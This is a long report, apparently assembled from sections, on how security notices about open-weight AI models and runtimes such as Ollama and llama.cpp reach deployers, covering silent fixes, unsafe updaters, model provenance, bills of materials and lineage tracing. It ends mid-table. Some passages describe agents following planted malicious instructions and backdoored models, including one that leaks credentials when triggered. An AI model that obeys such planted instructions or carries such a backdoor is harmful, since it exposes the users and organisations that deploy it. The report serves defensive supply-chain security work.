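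The "vulnerable" mark covers only known security flaws in the software that the model's script depends on, so a model that fails against every prompt injection could still lack the mark. The check runs when someone deploys the model, so a customer who deployed it earlier and hasn't redeployed it doesn't trigger the check. Neither does a customer who copied the weights to its own machines and no longer uses the catalogue.

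Developers share some information about flaws only with one another. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats among themselves. This may lead to better models and perhaps to public notices. But the law firm isn't a member, so it would hear only what a member decided to publish.

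Government evaluations are public and cover the behavioural flaws that CVE records mostly omit. In September 2025 CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. It found that agents built on the most secure of them were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks as the leading US models it tested. This finding is useful to anyone deploying the same model, and the evaluation names the version. But deployers hear of it through the news, if at all, because no scanner checks for it and CAISI has no list of who runs DeepSeek's models.

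### Fixes that nobody announced

All these routes assume that someone writes a notice. In February 2026 Ollama fixed a critical flaw without one.

Dor Attias of the security company Cyera found that Ollama used the size stated in a model file without checking it. An attacker could upload a tiny file with an enormous stated size, and Ollama would read past the end of the file into neighbouring memory, which might hold other users' conversations or passwords. The attacker could then have Ollama send that data to an outside server. None of this required a login. Cyera estimated in its write-up, reproduced in GCVE's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), that the flaw could affect 300,000 servers.

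*Three Ollama CVEs in One Week* (Hartmann, 2026) dates the release of the corrected version, 0.17.1, to February 24. The release notes describe support for a new family of models, better use of memory and web search, but don't mention security. According to the timeline in Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)*, Attias warned Ollama on February 26 that this omission left operators exposed. Ollama had asked him to obtain the CVE identifier himself. He applied to MITRE on March 2 and wrote again on March 26, but got no answer. On April 26 he contacted Echo, another numbering authority, which assigned an identifier on April 28 and published the record on May 1.

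For about two months, a scanner that depended on CVE records could not have flagged the flaw. The corrected code was public during that time, so anyone, including an attacker, could compare it with the previous version to look for the flaw.

Maintainers have a legitimate reason to delay a notice briefly. If they describe a flaw on the day they release the fix, attackers learn of it while nearly everyone is still running the old version. Waiting a few days lets some users upgrade first. But users have little reason to upgrade quickly when a release seems to offer only new features, so the benefit of waiting fades quickly, and a two-month delay is hard to justify on these grounds.

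Sometimes a report produces neither a fix nor a response. According to the records for CVE-2026-78147 and CVE-2026-86317, both in llama.cpp, the project's issue tracker automatically closed the original reports because nobody had added to them. A deployer who found one of those reports might assume the problem had been fixed because the report was closed.

### Notices that arrive before the fix

Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the maintainers privately and agrees to an embargo, which means keeping the flaw secret until a fix is ready. Deployers then get the notice and the fix together, provided the embargo holds. If it is broken or was never arranged, attackers and deployers learn of the flaw on the same day, and attackers can exploit it while deployers can do little without a fix.

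Flaws in ordinary software can also become public before a fix exists. The Hacker News' *Two CVSS 9.0 Linux KSMBD RCE Flaws Disclosed on Public Mailing Lists* (2026) reports that two severe flaws in the Linux kernel's file-sharing component appeared on public mailing lists in October 2026, before the main kernel had a fix for either. The LMCache flaw became public that same month, also without a fix, and The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) warned that an attacker could take over a server without logging in. The advisory that OffSeq copied came later and named version 0.5.6 as the fix.

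The early LMCache notice was still useful. The attack worked only if the operator had made one of LMCache's servers reachable from other machines, and an operator who learned this could change the setting the same day. A notice that describes the conditions for an attack lets deployers act while they wait for a fix.

Open development makes it difficult to keep a flaw secret. The record for CVE-2026-78148 links to a public report and a proposed fix that had not yet been accepted when the record appeared. Anyone could therefore read how to crash the program's server before an official version without the flaw was available.

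Notices can also go out without the maintainers' involvement, which leaves them incomplete. On April 22, 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, published one about another memory flaw in Ollama. NewMaxx (2026) points out in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* that CERT/CC had no confirmed fix to recommend and that nobody had publicly established whether version 0.17.1 already fixed the flaw. Upgrading was the best available advice, but operators who upgraded couldn't be sure they were protected.

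### When the updater is the flaw

An automatic updater fetches corrected software without anyone having to read a notice. Ollama's Windows version has one, switched on by default, but in January 2026 the security company Striga reported that the updater was unsafe.

An updater should check that a download really comes from the software's maker, normally by verifying a digital signature. CERT Polska (2026), Poland's national computer emergency team, reports that the Windows version of Ollama had a function for this check, but it always reported success. A second flaw let the update server choose where the file was saved on the user's machine. An attacker who could pose as that server could put a program in the folder whose contents Windows runs at every login, and the user would see no warning. Striga found that the Mac version checked signatures properly.

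The attacker has to control what the updater receives. In Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama's auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say*, Bartłomiej Dmitruk of Striga said an attacker could do this by breaking into the update service, tampering with settings on the victim's machine, or intercepting the connection with a forged certificate. Hartmann considers hotel and conference Wi-Fi sufficient access. That seems to understate the difficulty, because someone who controls the Wi-Fi still needs a certificate that the victim's computer will accept.

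Striga wrote to Ollama's published security address and got no reply. One maintainer acknowledged a message sent to a personal address, then stopped replying. After five weeks CERT Polska took over, and it published its notice on April 29, when there was still no fix. Dmitruk advised turning off automatic downloads. Windows users who did so would lose the only route that delivered fixes automatically and would have to watch for notices again.

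The notices were not easy to use because the full range of vulnerable versions was unclear. CERT Polska listed versions 0.12.10 to 0.17.5 because testing had confirmed those, and it warned that others might be vulnerable too. Striga then checked the code of later releases and found the same flaws up to 0.22.0. Hartmann, who works at the security company Mondoo, extended this to 0.23.2. A scanner that checked only for CERT Polska's range would have passed a laptop running 0.20.0, even though that version was vulnerable. Mondoo set its own scanner to flag every Windows version from 0.12.10 onwards until a fix came out, so two firms with the same laptop could have had opposite results depending on their scanner.

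Ollama's developers added the fix to the source code on May 11 and released it in version 0.23.3. The release notes describe it in one line, "app: harden update flows", with no CVE number or mention of security. Hartmann had advised users to keep automatic downloads off until Ollama published a fix that named the two CVE numbers. Anyone who relied on the release notes for those numbers would have kept waiting after the fix was out. Hartmann had also identified the exact code change to look for, so users who checked for it could have recognised the release.

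Users had been able to turn off the updater only since version 0.17.1, which also quietly fixed the memory flaw. According to the notes for 0.17.4, people on 0.17.1 won't get the new version automatically and must download it again. They would learn this only by reading the notes for a version they hadn't installed.

### From disclosure to the deployer's screen

The llama.cpp flaw of November 2026 was handled much better. Suppose the law firm has moved to the larger gpt-oss-120b and runs it with llama.cpp on two machines, because the model doesn't fit on one. The firm splits the work between them using llama.cpp's RPC server, an optional component that accepts instructions over the network without a password.

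Min P. Hong of the company SEWORKS found that a specially crafted request could make this component write to memory it should not access. An attacker able to reach the server could crash it or run code on it. The project released a corrected build, b12658, on November 24, according to *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026). The firm could have learned very little from the appearance of a new build alone, because the build number had advanced by 54 since b12604 came out three days earlier.

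VulnCheck, a security company and CVE numbering authority, disclosed the flaw on November 26, and the CVE record came out the same day. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), a page that republishes such records, lists the product, the affected builds from b11450 up to the fix, and a severity score of 9.3. Faisal gives the score as 9.8, but both scores count as critical.

From there the notice could reach the firm automatically. A scanner that reads CVE records directly and can identify the firm's build would pick up the record at its next update and show the IT manager a critical alert. A scanner that waits for NIST might take longer, because the flaw was not on the government's list of exploited vulnerabilities, which would have given it priority. Without an alert, the manager might have seen Faisal's article on November 29.

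The manager would still have to read more than the score, because the flaw affects only machines that run the RPC server. The alert is right for this firm, but a firm that runs llama.cpp on a single machine would probably get the same red alert for no reason. By one count that Faisal cites, this was the third critical flaw in the RPC server in about five weeks. The project's documentation had long called the server "fragile and insecure" and warned against using it on an open network.

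Suppose that in the same week a researcher finds a backdoor in a popular quantised copy of gpt-oss-20b, which another law firm uses to review contracts. The researcher tells Hugging Face and the copy's publisher, and posts the evidence online.

The backdoor in the copied model may never get a CVE identifier. Even if it does, most scanners look for installed programs and would miss a file of weights in a folder. The hub's malware scan found nothing because the file contains no malicious code. OpenAI didn't make the copy and doesn't know who uses it. The copy's publisher has no email addresses for its users because it didn't restrict access.

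Hugging Face or the publisher can put a warning on the repository page, but only people who visit the page will see it. The firm downloaded the file eight months ago, renamed it `contracts.gguf` and has had no reason to go back since. It would learn of the backdoor only if someone there had recorded where the file came from and checked the page again, or happened to read the researcher's post. If Hugging Face removed the repository, new users would be safe, but an employee who returned to the page might find only an error message that gave no reason.

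## How can an organisation tell whether its own copy is affected?

Suppose the firm with the backdoored model does come across the researcher's post. The post gives the address of a repository on Hugging Face, and the firm has a file named `contracts.gguf`. To tell whether the file came from that repository, the firm needs an identifier that doesn't change when someone renames the file.

### Names, commits and digests

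A repository name such as `openai/gpt-oss-20b` identifies a place on the hub where the publisher can change the files. Some of Unsloth's template corrections went into OpenAI's repository after the release, so two firms can both run `openai/gpt-oss-20b` and have different templates.

Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository managed by Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to code. Every saved change is a commit, and Git gives it a hash, a string of 40 characters computed from the repository's contents and history. If the publisher changes any file, the new commit has a different hash. A model's name and commit hash together therefore identify one version of its weights, tokenizer, configuration and template.

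A digest is the hash of a single file, usually a SHA-256 hash. The firm can compute the digest of `contracts.gguf` with one command and compare it with the digest that Hugging Face shows for each large file. If they match, the files are identical. If they differ, the firm learns only that the files are not identical, because changing a single weight changes the whole digest.

An advisory that names only a commit can mislead. When a publisher corrects a typo in the model card, the commit hash changes but the digest of the weights doesn't. A firm that downloads the model after that may have the same flawed weights under a different commit. Commit hashes also have no order, unlike llama.cpp's build numbers, so the hash alone doesn't show whether a copy is older or newer than the one in the advisory. It is better to list the digests of the affected files as well.

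Scanners need this information in a fixed format. The usual one is the package URL, which Ecma TC54's *Package-URL specification* defines as a sequence of up to seven parts, including the type of package, its name and its version. For a Hugging Face model, the version is the commit hash:

`pkg:huggingface/openai/gpt-oss-20b@<commit hash>`

A package URL can omit the version, in which case it identifies only the repository. Even a URL that includes the commit may not identify the file in use. A repository of quantised copies often holds the same model at a dozen levels of compression, and the firm probably runs only one of them.

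### What pinning adds

A start-up script that fetches a model by name shows where the files came from, but not which files they were. In Ollama, a name without a tag means the tag `latest`, which the publisher can later point at different files.

A firm can keep track of which version of a model it runs by pinning the commit. In vLLM, for example, a firm that sets the revision to a full commit hash gets the same files at every restart. A branch or tag name doesn't pin the files, because the publisher can move the branch or tag to a different commit. Some companies also keep their own copies in a private registry. *Hugging Face Repositories*, JFrog's manual for one such product, tells users to store each model under its name and a revision ID that corresponds to a Git commit hash. When an advisory arrives, the firm can look up the hash instead of trying to work out what the hub contained when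 it loaded the model.

A firm that didn't pin a commit may still be able to find out which one it downloaded. Hugging Face's download library saves files in a folder named after the commit, so the hash is often still on the disk. This doesn't help if someone has moved the weights out of that folder and deleted the rest, as may have happened with `contracts.gguf`.

Pinning also keeps corrections out. A firm that pinned gpt-oss to its first commit in August 2025 will keep the original template errors until someone changes the hash.

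### AI bills of materials

A hash in a start-up script helps only people who know where to look. A company with forty models needs a list that its scanner can search. For ordinary software, this list is called a software bill of materials (SBOM) and records the components in a program. An AI bill of materials also records the models and datasets. SPDX and CycloneDX are the two common formats for both.

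Governments have published guidance on what the list should contain. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, written with 17 partner agencies and published in July 2026, calls for each component's name, version, producer, licence and hash, and at least one machine-readable identifier, such as a package URL. The hash and the licence are new since the 2021 edition. The guidance covers AI software but adds no fields for it.

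According to CISA, the recipient of a software bill of materials (SBOM) should be able to conclude that a new vulnerability doesn't affect them if the vulnerable component isn't listed. But the same passage allows an SBOM to leave out files that aren't code. Weights are arguably not code, so a supplier could list llama.cpp, omit the model and still follow the guidance. Its customer would then wrongly conclude that an advisory about the model didn't apply.

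The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) had covered much of this in May, in voluntary guidance on bills of materials for AI. Its list for each model includes an identifier, a version, a hash of the weights or model file, a description that covers lineage (the earlier models it came from), and a link to a database of known vulnerabilities in the model or system.

The two documents define the relationship between components differently, which matters for derivatives. CISA's definition covers a component that another one needs in order to operate. A fine-tuned model doesn't need its parent after training, so the parent could be missing from the list. The G7 definition also covers a component that is "largely derived" from another. A scanner can follow such a link from an advisory about a base model to its derivatives if the link is recorded in its own field. If the parent's name appears only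 in a text description, a person will probably have to read it.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examines how much of this information is available for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The study used an open-source tool to generate a bill of materials for each model, filling in what it could from the model's public page.

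| Field | What a scanner could do with it | Share filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Find possible matches | 100% |
| Package URL | Match the repository, and the commit if included | 100% |
| Version | Separate affected copies from unaffected ones | 100% |
| Hash of the weights | Match the exact file under any name | Not measured |
| Parent model | Find derivatives of an affected model | Not measured |
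| Link to known vulnerabilities | Look up existing notices | Not measured |

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look. The user gives the tool the model's address, so the tool always has the name it needs to build a package URL. Erfan and colleagues also checked only whether the version field was filled in, not whether it held a full commit hash.

Fields that depend on the publisher's own documentation were much less complete. The tool found a licence for 73% of the models, training datasets for 39%, technical limitations for 17% and a safety assessment for 10%. Nearly every model had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions were more than placeholder text. The tool may have missed some information. It found no statement of intended use for any model, and it seems unlikely that nearly 100,000 model cards all lack one.

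These are also bills of materials for public models. The law firm's fine-tuned copy isn't on the hub, so no outside tool can list it. The firm has to write the entry itself, ideally on the day it makes the copy.

With such a list, the firm could match advisories automatically, provided they were also in a machine-readable format. CISA points to two such formats, CSAF and VEX. A supplier can use VEX to state that a known flaw in a component doesn't affect its product. The publisher of a fine-tuned model could do the same for a flaw in its base model, so deployers wouldn't each have to test for it.

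### Does a derivative have its parent's flaw?

A flaw in a parent model often carries over to models derived from it, because fine-tuning and compression start from the parent's weights and leave most of what it learned in place. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cisco and the company VAIL, cites earlier experiments in which planted backdoors survived further training, including safety training.

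A derivative can also lose a flaw. Unsloth's copies of gpt-oss don't have the template errors that OpenAI's had at release. If a developer's pickle file contains malicious code, someone who converts the weights to GGUF gets a file without it, though the conversion may run the code on their machine. A derivative can have new flaws too, such as the loss of protections in compression or the backdoor in the second law firm's copy.

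Chang and colleagues conclude that a model's lineage shows how a flaw could have reached it, but that only separate testing can show whether it did. So a deployer needs to know which model its copy was derived from to decide what to test for.

The publisher's name doesn't reliably identify a model's parent. NVIDIA publishes its Nemotron models under its own brand, but of the 46 in VAIL's catalogue, 27 started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen models and nine from Meta's Llama. A company that runs one of those 27 should read advisories about Qwen.

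### Declared parents

NVIDIA documents where these models came from, but many publishers don't. Hugging Face has a `base_model` tag for this, but it is optional and nobody checks it. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, cite an earlier finding that over 60% of the models on the hub have no documented parent, and mention that Hugging Face once asked volunteers to add missing tags by hand. Even a correct tag normally gives only the parent's repository name, not the commit the derivative started from.

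The text of the model card sometimes names the parent when the tag doesn't. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 2,055 cases with known parents, nearly all of them fine-tuned models, using data that didn't include the tags. A simple program extracted every model name from each card, and the right parent was among them in 54.3% of cases. A firm that searches its model cards this way would miss nearly half the parents, and perhaps more among models whose publishers document little.

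The documentation may also omit how the publisher made the derivative. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, examined 317,133 language models and found that over half lacked this information, and over half lacked a licence. They trained a program to predict missing details from each model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. For instance, derived models often drop general settings such as temperature, while others gain settings for compression. The program identified a model's general type correctly 97.7% of the time and its task 91.3%. Such predictions could help a company decide which undocumented models to examine first, but they aren't enough to conclude that an advisory doesn't apply.

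### Finding the parent from the weights

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, compares the weights themselves. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights stay close to its parent's. Separately trained models don't have this similarity, even if they have the same structure. The tool reads the same sample positions in every model, about 100 to 300 MB of a 15 GB model, and compares them with stored samples from 37 base models. It can also compare compressed copies. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 for similarity with its original, where 1 is a perfect match, and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

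To measure the tool's errors, Bin Adil and Aamir took 15 real models whose makers had documented their origins and compared each with eight possible parents. Of the 120 pairs, 13 were true matches. The tool found all 13 and wrongly matched none of the other 107. But the test was small, so by a standard statistical estimate the tool could still miss a fifth of true parents and wrongly match nearly 3% of unrelated pairs.

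The tool is better at identifying a model's family than its version. A model fine-tuned from Mistral-7B can match versions 0.1 and 0.3 about equally well, in which case the tool reports a tie. If an advisory covers only version 0.1, the deployer still doesn't know whether it applies to their copy.

Some kinds of descent are harder to trace. Casper and colleagues listed merged models, which combine the weights of several parents, as an unsolved problem for methods of this kind. modelDNA has made some progress on them, and in one test it recovered the proportions of a merge to within 0.011 of the published recipe. modelDNA can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate another's outputs, because no weights pass between the two. Some specially built backdoors can pass to the new model this way, according to research that Chang and colleagues cite. Someone who wants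 to hide a model's origin can also alter its weights to defeat the comparison.

Other methods compare models' behaviour. VAIL runs each model on the same inputs and finds its 100 closest neighbours in a catalogue of 1,159 models. For Nemotron models built on Qwen weights, an average of 28% of the neighbours were Qwen models, compared with 15% of the whole catalogue. This is clear evidence that the group resembles Qwen models, but the figure for individual models ranged from 0% to 54%, so a deployer can't rule out Qwen ancestry just because its own model has few Qwen neighbours.

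Developers could make this check easier by hiding an identifying pattern, called a watermark, in the model's weights. Casper and colleagues report that existing watermarks can become undetectable after fine-tuning, merging or compression, which is when a deployer would need them. They also reviewed the technical reports for ten widely downloaded families of open-weight models, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss, and found no mention of watermarks or any other method of tracing copies.

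### What a signature proves

A firm that compares its file with the digest on a hub page is trusting the page. An attacker who takes over the publisher's account can replace the file, and the page will then show the replacement's digest. Cryptographic signing protects against this. The publisher signs the digest with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who controls the account but doesn't have the secret key can't produce a valid signature for a different file.

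Markovic reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA, in their October 2026 guidance, advise organisations to "establish provenance before behavior", which means confirming that the file is the one its publisher released before testing what it does. They say this is because no number of behavioural tests can show which model it is. If a model has no signature, they advise the organisation to record its integrity as an open risk.

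A valid signature doesn't show that the published file is sound. The security company ProjectDiscovery built a backdoored model from an open base model, a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. The researchers ran it in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, where it handed over a project's credentials when its trigger appeared. If ProjectDiscovery had signed that model, the signature would have been valid.

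A signature also covers only the file that the publisher signed. OpenAI's signature on gpt-oss couldn't verify a copy that someone else compressed, because compression changes the file. The law firm could look for a copy signed by whoever compressed it, and decide whether to trust them. Or it could download the developer's original, check its signature, and compress it itself, so that it has one fewer party to trust. If it does neither but follows the Microsoft and NVIDIA advice, the question will at least be on a list that someone has to review.

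### Tracing one advisory to one internal model

Suppose an advisory reports a backdoor in an invented base model, `examplelab/base-8b`. The advisory names the commit `4f2a9c1` and gives the digest of the weights file. An insurance company downloaded this model in March, fine-tuned it on its own claims letters, compressed the result and deployed it as `claims-helper-v3.gguf`.

| Record the company might have | What a search would find |
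|---|---|
| Name of the file in service | Nothing |
| Digest of the file in service | Nothing, because fine-tuning and compression changed it |
| `base_model` tag on an internal model card | The right base model, but not the commit |
| Private registry with the original download | The affected commit, but not what the company made from it |
| Bill of materials listing only software | llama.cpp, but no model |
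| Bill of materials with the parent's package URL and commit | The model in service, and the affected commit |
| Training log with the digest of the starting weights | The model in service, and the affected weights |
| Comparison of the weights with known base models | Probably the right family, perhaps not the version |

An ordinary scanner would check the first two records and report that the company was safe. The company is most likely to learn whether its copy is affected if someone recorded the parent model while they still knew which model it was.

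The bill of materials should include the digest of the weights as well as the commit. If the company had downloaded the model a day after the commit in the advisory, when Examplelab had just corrected a typo in the model card, the bill of materials would list a different commit, and a scanner looking for `4f2a9c1` would find no match. The weights would be unchanged, so the digest in the training log would still match the one in the advisory.

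If the company has none of these records, it can look inside the model file. GGUF files can store the names of the model and its parent, which conversion tools often copy from the model card. If the names are missing, the company can compare the weights with those of likely parents or ask the engineer who built the model.

Once the company has found the match, it has to test its own copy, ideally with a trigger from the advisory. If the trigger works, the copy is affected. If nothing happens, the fine-tuning may have removed the backdoor or only changed the wording that sets it off.

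## Do people stop using a model once it is flagged?

A deployer that knows a warning applies to its copy of a model can still keep using it. Nobody can count how often this happens, because outsiders can't see a model running inside, say, a law firm. Researchers have instead studied public code on GitHub, models and apps on Hugging Face, and servers open to anyone on the internet. They found that many people refer to flagged models and some run software with old, well-known security holes. There is much less evidence on whether the warnings changed what anyone did.

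### Where flagged models turn up

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had flagged by January 2026. The flags came from Insights DB, a public database that the company Protect AI built by scanning Hugging Face. They cover attack code that runs when a program loads a model file, unsafe operations that run while the model is in use, and backdoors built into the model's structure. They don't cover jailbreaks or other behavioural flaws, so the study can't show whether people stop using a model after someone finds it easy to manipulate.

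Nguyen and colleagues searched GitHub for the exact names of the flagged models. They also used Hugging Face's `base_model` tags to find derivatives, and searched the code of Spaces, the apps that people host on Hugging Face.

| Where they looked | Flagged models found there | What refers to them or builds on them |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 repositories, with 21,313 mentions |
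| Repositories that produce software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 111 repositories, with 185 packages |
| Derivatives on Hugging Face | 136 (0.8%) | 419 fine-tuned models |
| Apps on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |

More than three-quarters of the flagged models don't appear in any of the GitHub code. Four models account for nearly half of the 419 derivatives, and one of them, the image-recognition model YOLO11, has 100. Most of the packages are container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Someone who installs one may not know which models it refers to.

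A mention in code doesn't show that a program loads the model, so the team looked more closely at the Python files that weren't tests. This left 1,156 files in 817 of the original 5,040 repositories. In the most common frameworks, they found 553 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way that could trigger the flaw. Of these, 533 involved code hidden in the model file. In 272 of those cases, the developer had used a loading function with no protection against hidden code, and in the other 261, the developer had left out or turned off an available protection.

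The figure of 261 probably overstates the danger. It includes code that calls the loading function in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, without requiring safetensors, a format that can hold only data. But Transformers already loads the safetensors file if the repository has one. PyTorch, the underlying library, has also restricted by default what a loaded file can do since version 2.6, released in January 2025, so the risk of running the same code varies between machines.

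None of the recurring code patterns included a check of the file's hash or origin, so these checks are evidently not routine. The method detects code that many projects share and could miss a check that only a few developers wrote.

### The case of one sentiment model

The flagged model with the most mentions, apart from test files, is `lxyuan/distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student`, which labels text in several languages as positive, neutral or negative. The scanner flagged it for code that runs on loading. Nguyen and colleagues, who shorten its name to `lxyuan/distilbert-student`, found 594 mentions of it in 449 repositories, along with 82 apps and 24 fine-tuned derivatives.

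According to the study, five of the repositories publish container images that include the model. One belongs to Activepieces, a tool for automating office work, which refers to the model in its Hugging Face plugin. But the plugin file is written in TypeScript rather than Python, so it may well just send text to a copy of the model running elsewhere.

The file formats of the 24 derivatives aren't good evidence of how their publishers responded to the warning about pickle. Only four use safetensors, and Transformers has saved models in that format by default since late 2023, so their publishers may simply have used a recent version. The other 20 use the older `.bin` format, which relies on pickle, although converting a model takes only a few lines of code. But a derivative need not contain the parent's attack code, because fine-tuning, like conversion to GGUF, writes a new file. The scanner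 hadn't checked most of the derivatives, but several of those it had checked had warnings about their pickle files.

It is also unclear whether the original flag was right. The model's Hugging Face page, *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student*, includes a log of the May 2023 training run, which used a standard script and saved the weights in the usual way. Nothing in the log explains how attack code got into the file, although someone could have added it later. Nguyen and colleagues say the scanner confirmed that the file was malicious, but they don't describe what the code does.

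By December 2024 the model's page also listed a safetensors version. Anyone who loaded the model through Transformers after that could get the safe file without changing their code. The study would still count them as using a flagged model because it searched for the model's name, which hadn't changed.

### Did the flag come before the use?

The study doesn't show whether developers adopted a model before or after the scanner flagged it, because Nguyen and colleagues used a single snapshot of the code and didn't compare the date of each mention with the date of the flag. Some of the 5,040 repositories may have added the model years earlier and not been maintained since, while others may have added it recently, when the warning was already visible.

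The snapshot also counts only developers who kept or adopted a flagged model. If a developer read the warning and deleted the model's name, the repository no longer turns up in the search, so the study can't show how many stopped using the model. Nguyen and colleagues write that developers still widely adopt these models despite the security advisories, which is more than their data show. The counts would be the same if most developers had never seen a flag, or if half of those who saw one had dropped the model.

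As a rough comparison, the sentiment model's page listed 15 fine-tuned versions and 52 apps in December 2024, and the study later counted 24 and 82. The study's bibliography dates the scanner's entry for the model to 2024. If the flag appeared then, people kept building on the model for at least a year afterwards. At least five of the 20 derivatives in `.bin` format must also be newer than December 2024, unless their publishers added the `base_model` tag to older models after that date.

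Downloads, by contrast, seem to have fallen. The December 2024 copy of the Hugging Face page showed about 1.9 million downloads for the previous month. The study gives 655,000, which can't be an all-time total if a single month had nearly three times as many. If it is also a monthly figure, downloads fell by about two-thirds. This doesn't show that the flag caused the drop, since one busy test system switching to another model could also have caused it.

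A better study could use Git history, which records when someone added or removed each line. It would also need the date each model was first flagged, which may be hard to get. The database entry reproduced in Palo Alto Networks' *jameslahm / yoloe* gives the date of the latest scan, March 11, 2025, which could be long after the first flag. The study would also need to compare flagged models with similar unflagged ones, since developers swap models for many reasons.

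### Wrong flags and hidden uses

Some flags are only suspicions. According to Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT-TCHST-301*, the scanner flags a model for one type of threat if its file is in a certain format and contains "potentially suspicious code". A developer who investigates such a flag and decides that the file is harmless has responded sensibly, but would appear in the study as having ignored a warning.

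The flagged model with the most mentions is a tiny image generator that Hugging Face published for testing software. It has 976 mentions in 350 repositories. Nguyen and colleagues note that developers mainly use it in automated tests rather than in products. They also acknowledge that a mention doesn't prove the code ever runs.

Other limits make the counts too low. The search missed private code, models from other hubs, and programs that assemble a model's name while they run. The law firm's chatbot would not appear in any of the table's four rows. Because of these gaps, Nguyen and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound. That seems fair for the number of people who refer to flagged models, but less so for the number in danger, because wrong flags and test files inflate it.

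### How model developers handle flaws in other people's software

A repair is better evidence than continued use because it shows that somebody noticed the problem. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looked for repairs in the GitHub repositories of 52 open-source language models. These repositories hold the code that developers publish alongside a model. That code relies on dependencies, which are packages that other people maintain.

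The team searched for accepted changes that mentioned security and reviewed 914 of them by hand. They found 100 that fixed a real vulnerability, all in nine of the 52 repositories (17.3%). More popular repositories tended to have more fixes.

Most of the fixes were easy. In 79 of the 100, the maintainers only had to move to a newer version of a dependency, and 80% of all fixes consisted of one addition and one deletion. So effort doesn't explain why the other 43 repositories had no fixes. Their maintainers may not have known about the flaws, or may have stopped working on the code. The average repository dated from 2021, and many probably hold research code that nobody maintains any more.

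When maintainers did update a dependency, half the updates came within 11 days of the fixed version's release, and the slowest took 502 days. These figures exclude projects that never updated, so they don't show how quickly a typical project fixes its flaws.

Maintainers also seem to have been selective about which flaws they fixed. Flaws that let an attacker crash a program were the most common kind in the dependencies (262 of 890) but accounted for few of the fixes. Flaws that let an attacker run code made up a larger share of the fixes than of the flaws in the dependencies. This is a sensible way to use limited time, and it suggests that a notice is more likely to get a response if it explains the flaw's consequences.

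Of the 33 repositories that listed which versions of their dependencies to install, 25 allowed at least one version with a known flaw. Liu and colleagues found a flaw in 19.8% of the entries that named an exact version and 28.5% of those that gave a range. The second figure overstates the risk of ranges, because an entry such as "version 4 or later" counts as vulnerable if any version in the range has a flaw, even though a new installation would normally fetch the latest one. An entry that names a flawed version exactly will install that version every time. The entry for StarCoder, a model for writing code, named version 4.28.1 of Transformers, which has known flaws.

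These are developers' habits, and deployers' habits may be better or worse. But a deployer that follows the developer's installation instructions exactly installs whatever versions the developer last specified.

### What internet scans can show about patching

Scans of exposed servers give more direct evidence about deployers, because each server is a program that someone is running. Most scans look for Ollama, which is easy to recognise from outside. But the servers they find are not typical. Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on by default, though GCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) notes that operators commonly open it to the network. Its local interface also doesn't ask for a login. An operator who puts such a server on the open internet is probably less careful than the law firm's IT staff.

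The security company Rapid7 scanned for open Ollama servers on November 10, 2026, and read the list of models on each. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, reports that 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (54.8%) showed signs that strangers had used them. Of the servers scanned, 3,091 had models with odd names such as `zzvitals-beacon`, and some of these names included the server's own address. On 1,817 servers, someone had loaded a model from a bare numerical address instead of a normal hub.

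The scan looked for exposure and intrusion, which can also affect an up-to-date server, but the results do suggest that the operators weren't paying much attention. The strange models appeared in the ordinary list that Ollama shows to anyone who requests it, so an operator who looked would have seen them. People who don't notice a stranger's model on their own server are unlikely to notice a CVE record about it.

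Other scans have mainly counted servers, and their totals vary widely. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) found 155,423 Ollama servers in April 2025 using FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* counted 175,108 in 130 countries. A search on Shodan, a similar engine, found 1,139 servers in September 2025. When the newsletter insecurestack repeated it in April 2026 for *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, it found over 25,000, partly because Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a broader search that found 36,769 AI services of several kinds, only 2% of which required a login. Because the totals vary so much, a fall from one scan to the next wouldn't show that operators had responded to a warning.

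Software versions are more informative. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) found that in February 2026 roughly 1,000 of 12,269 exposed servers, or 8%, ran a version open to CVE-2024-37032. This flaw lets an attacker who runs a fake model registry write files onto the server and then take full control of it. The notice should have been among the easiest to act on, since the flaw had been public since 2024 with a CVE number and a fix, and a popular hacking tool includes a ready-made attack.

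| Scan | Exposed Ollama servers | What it recorded about them |
|---|---|---|
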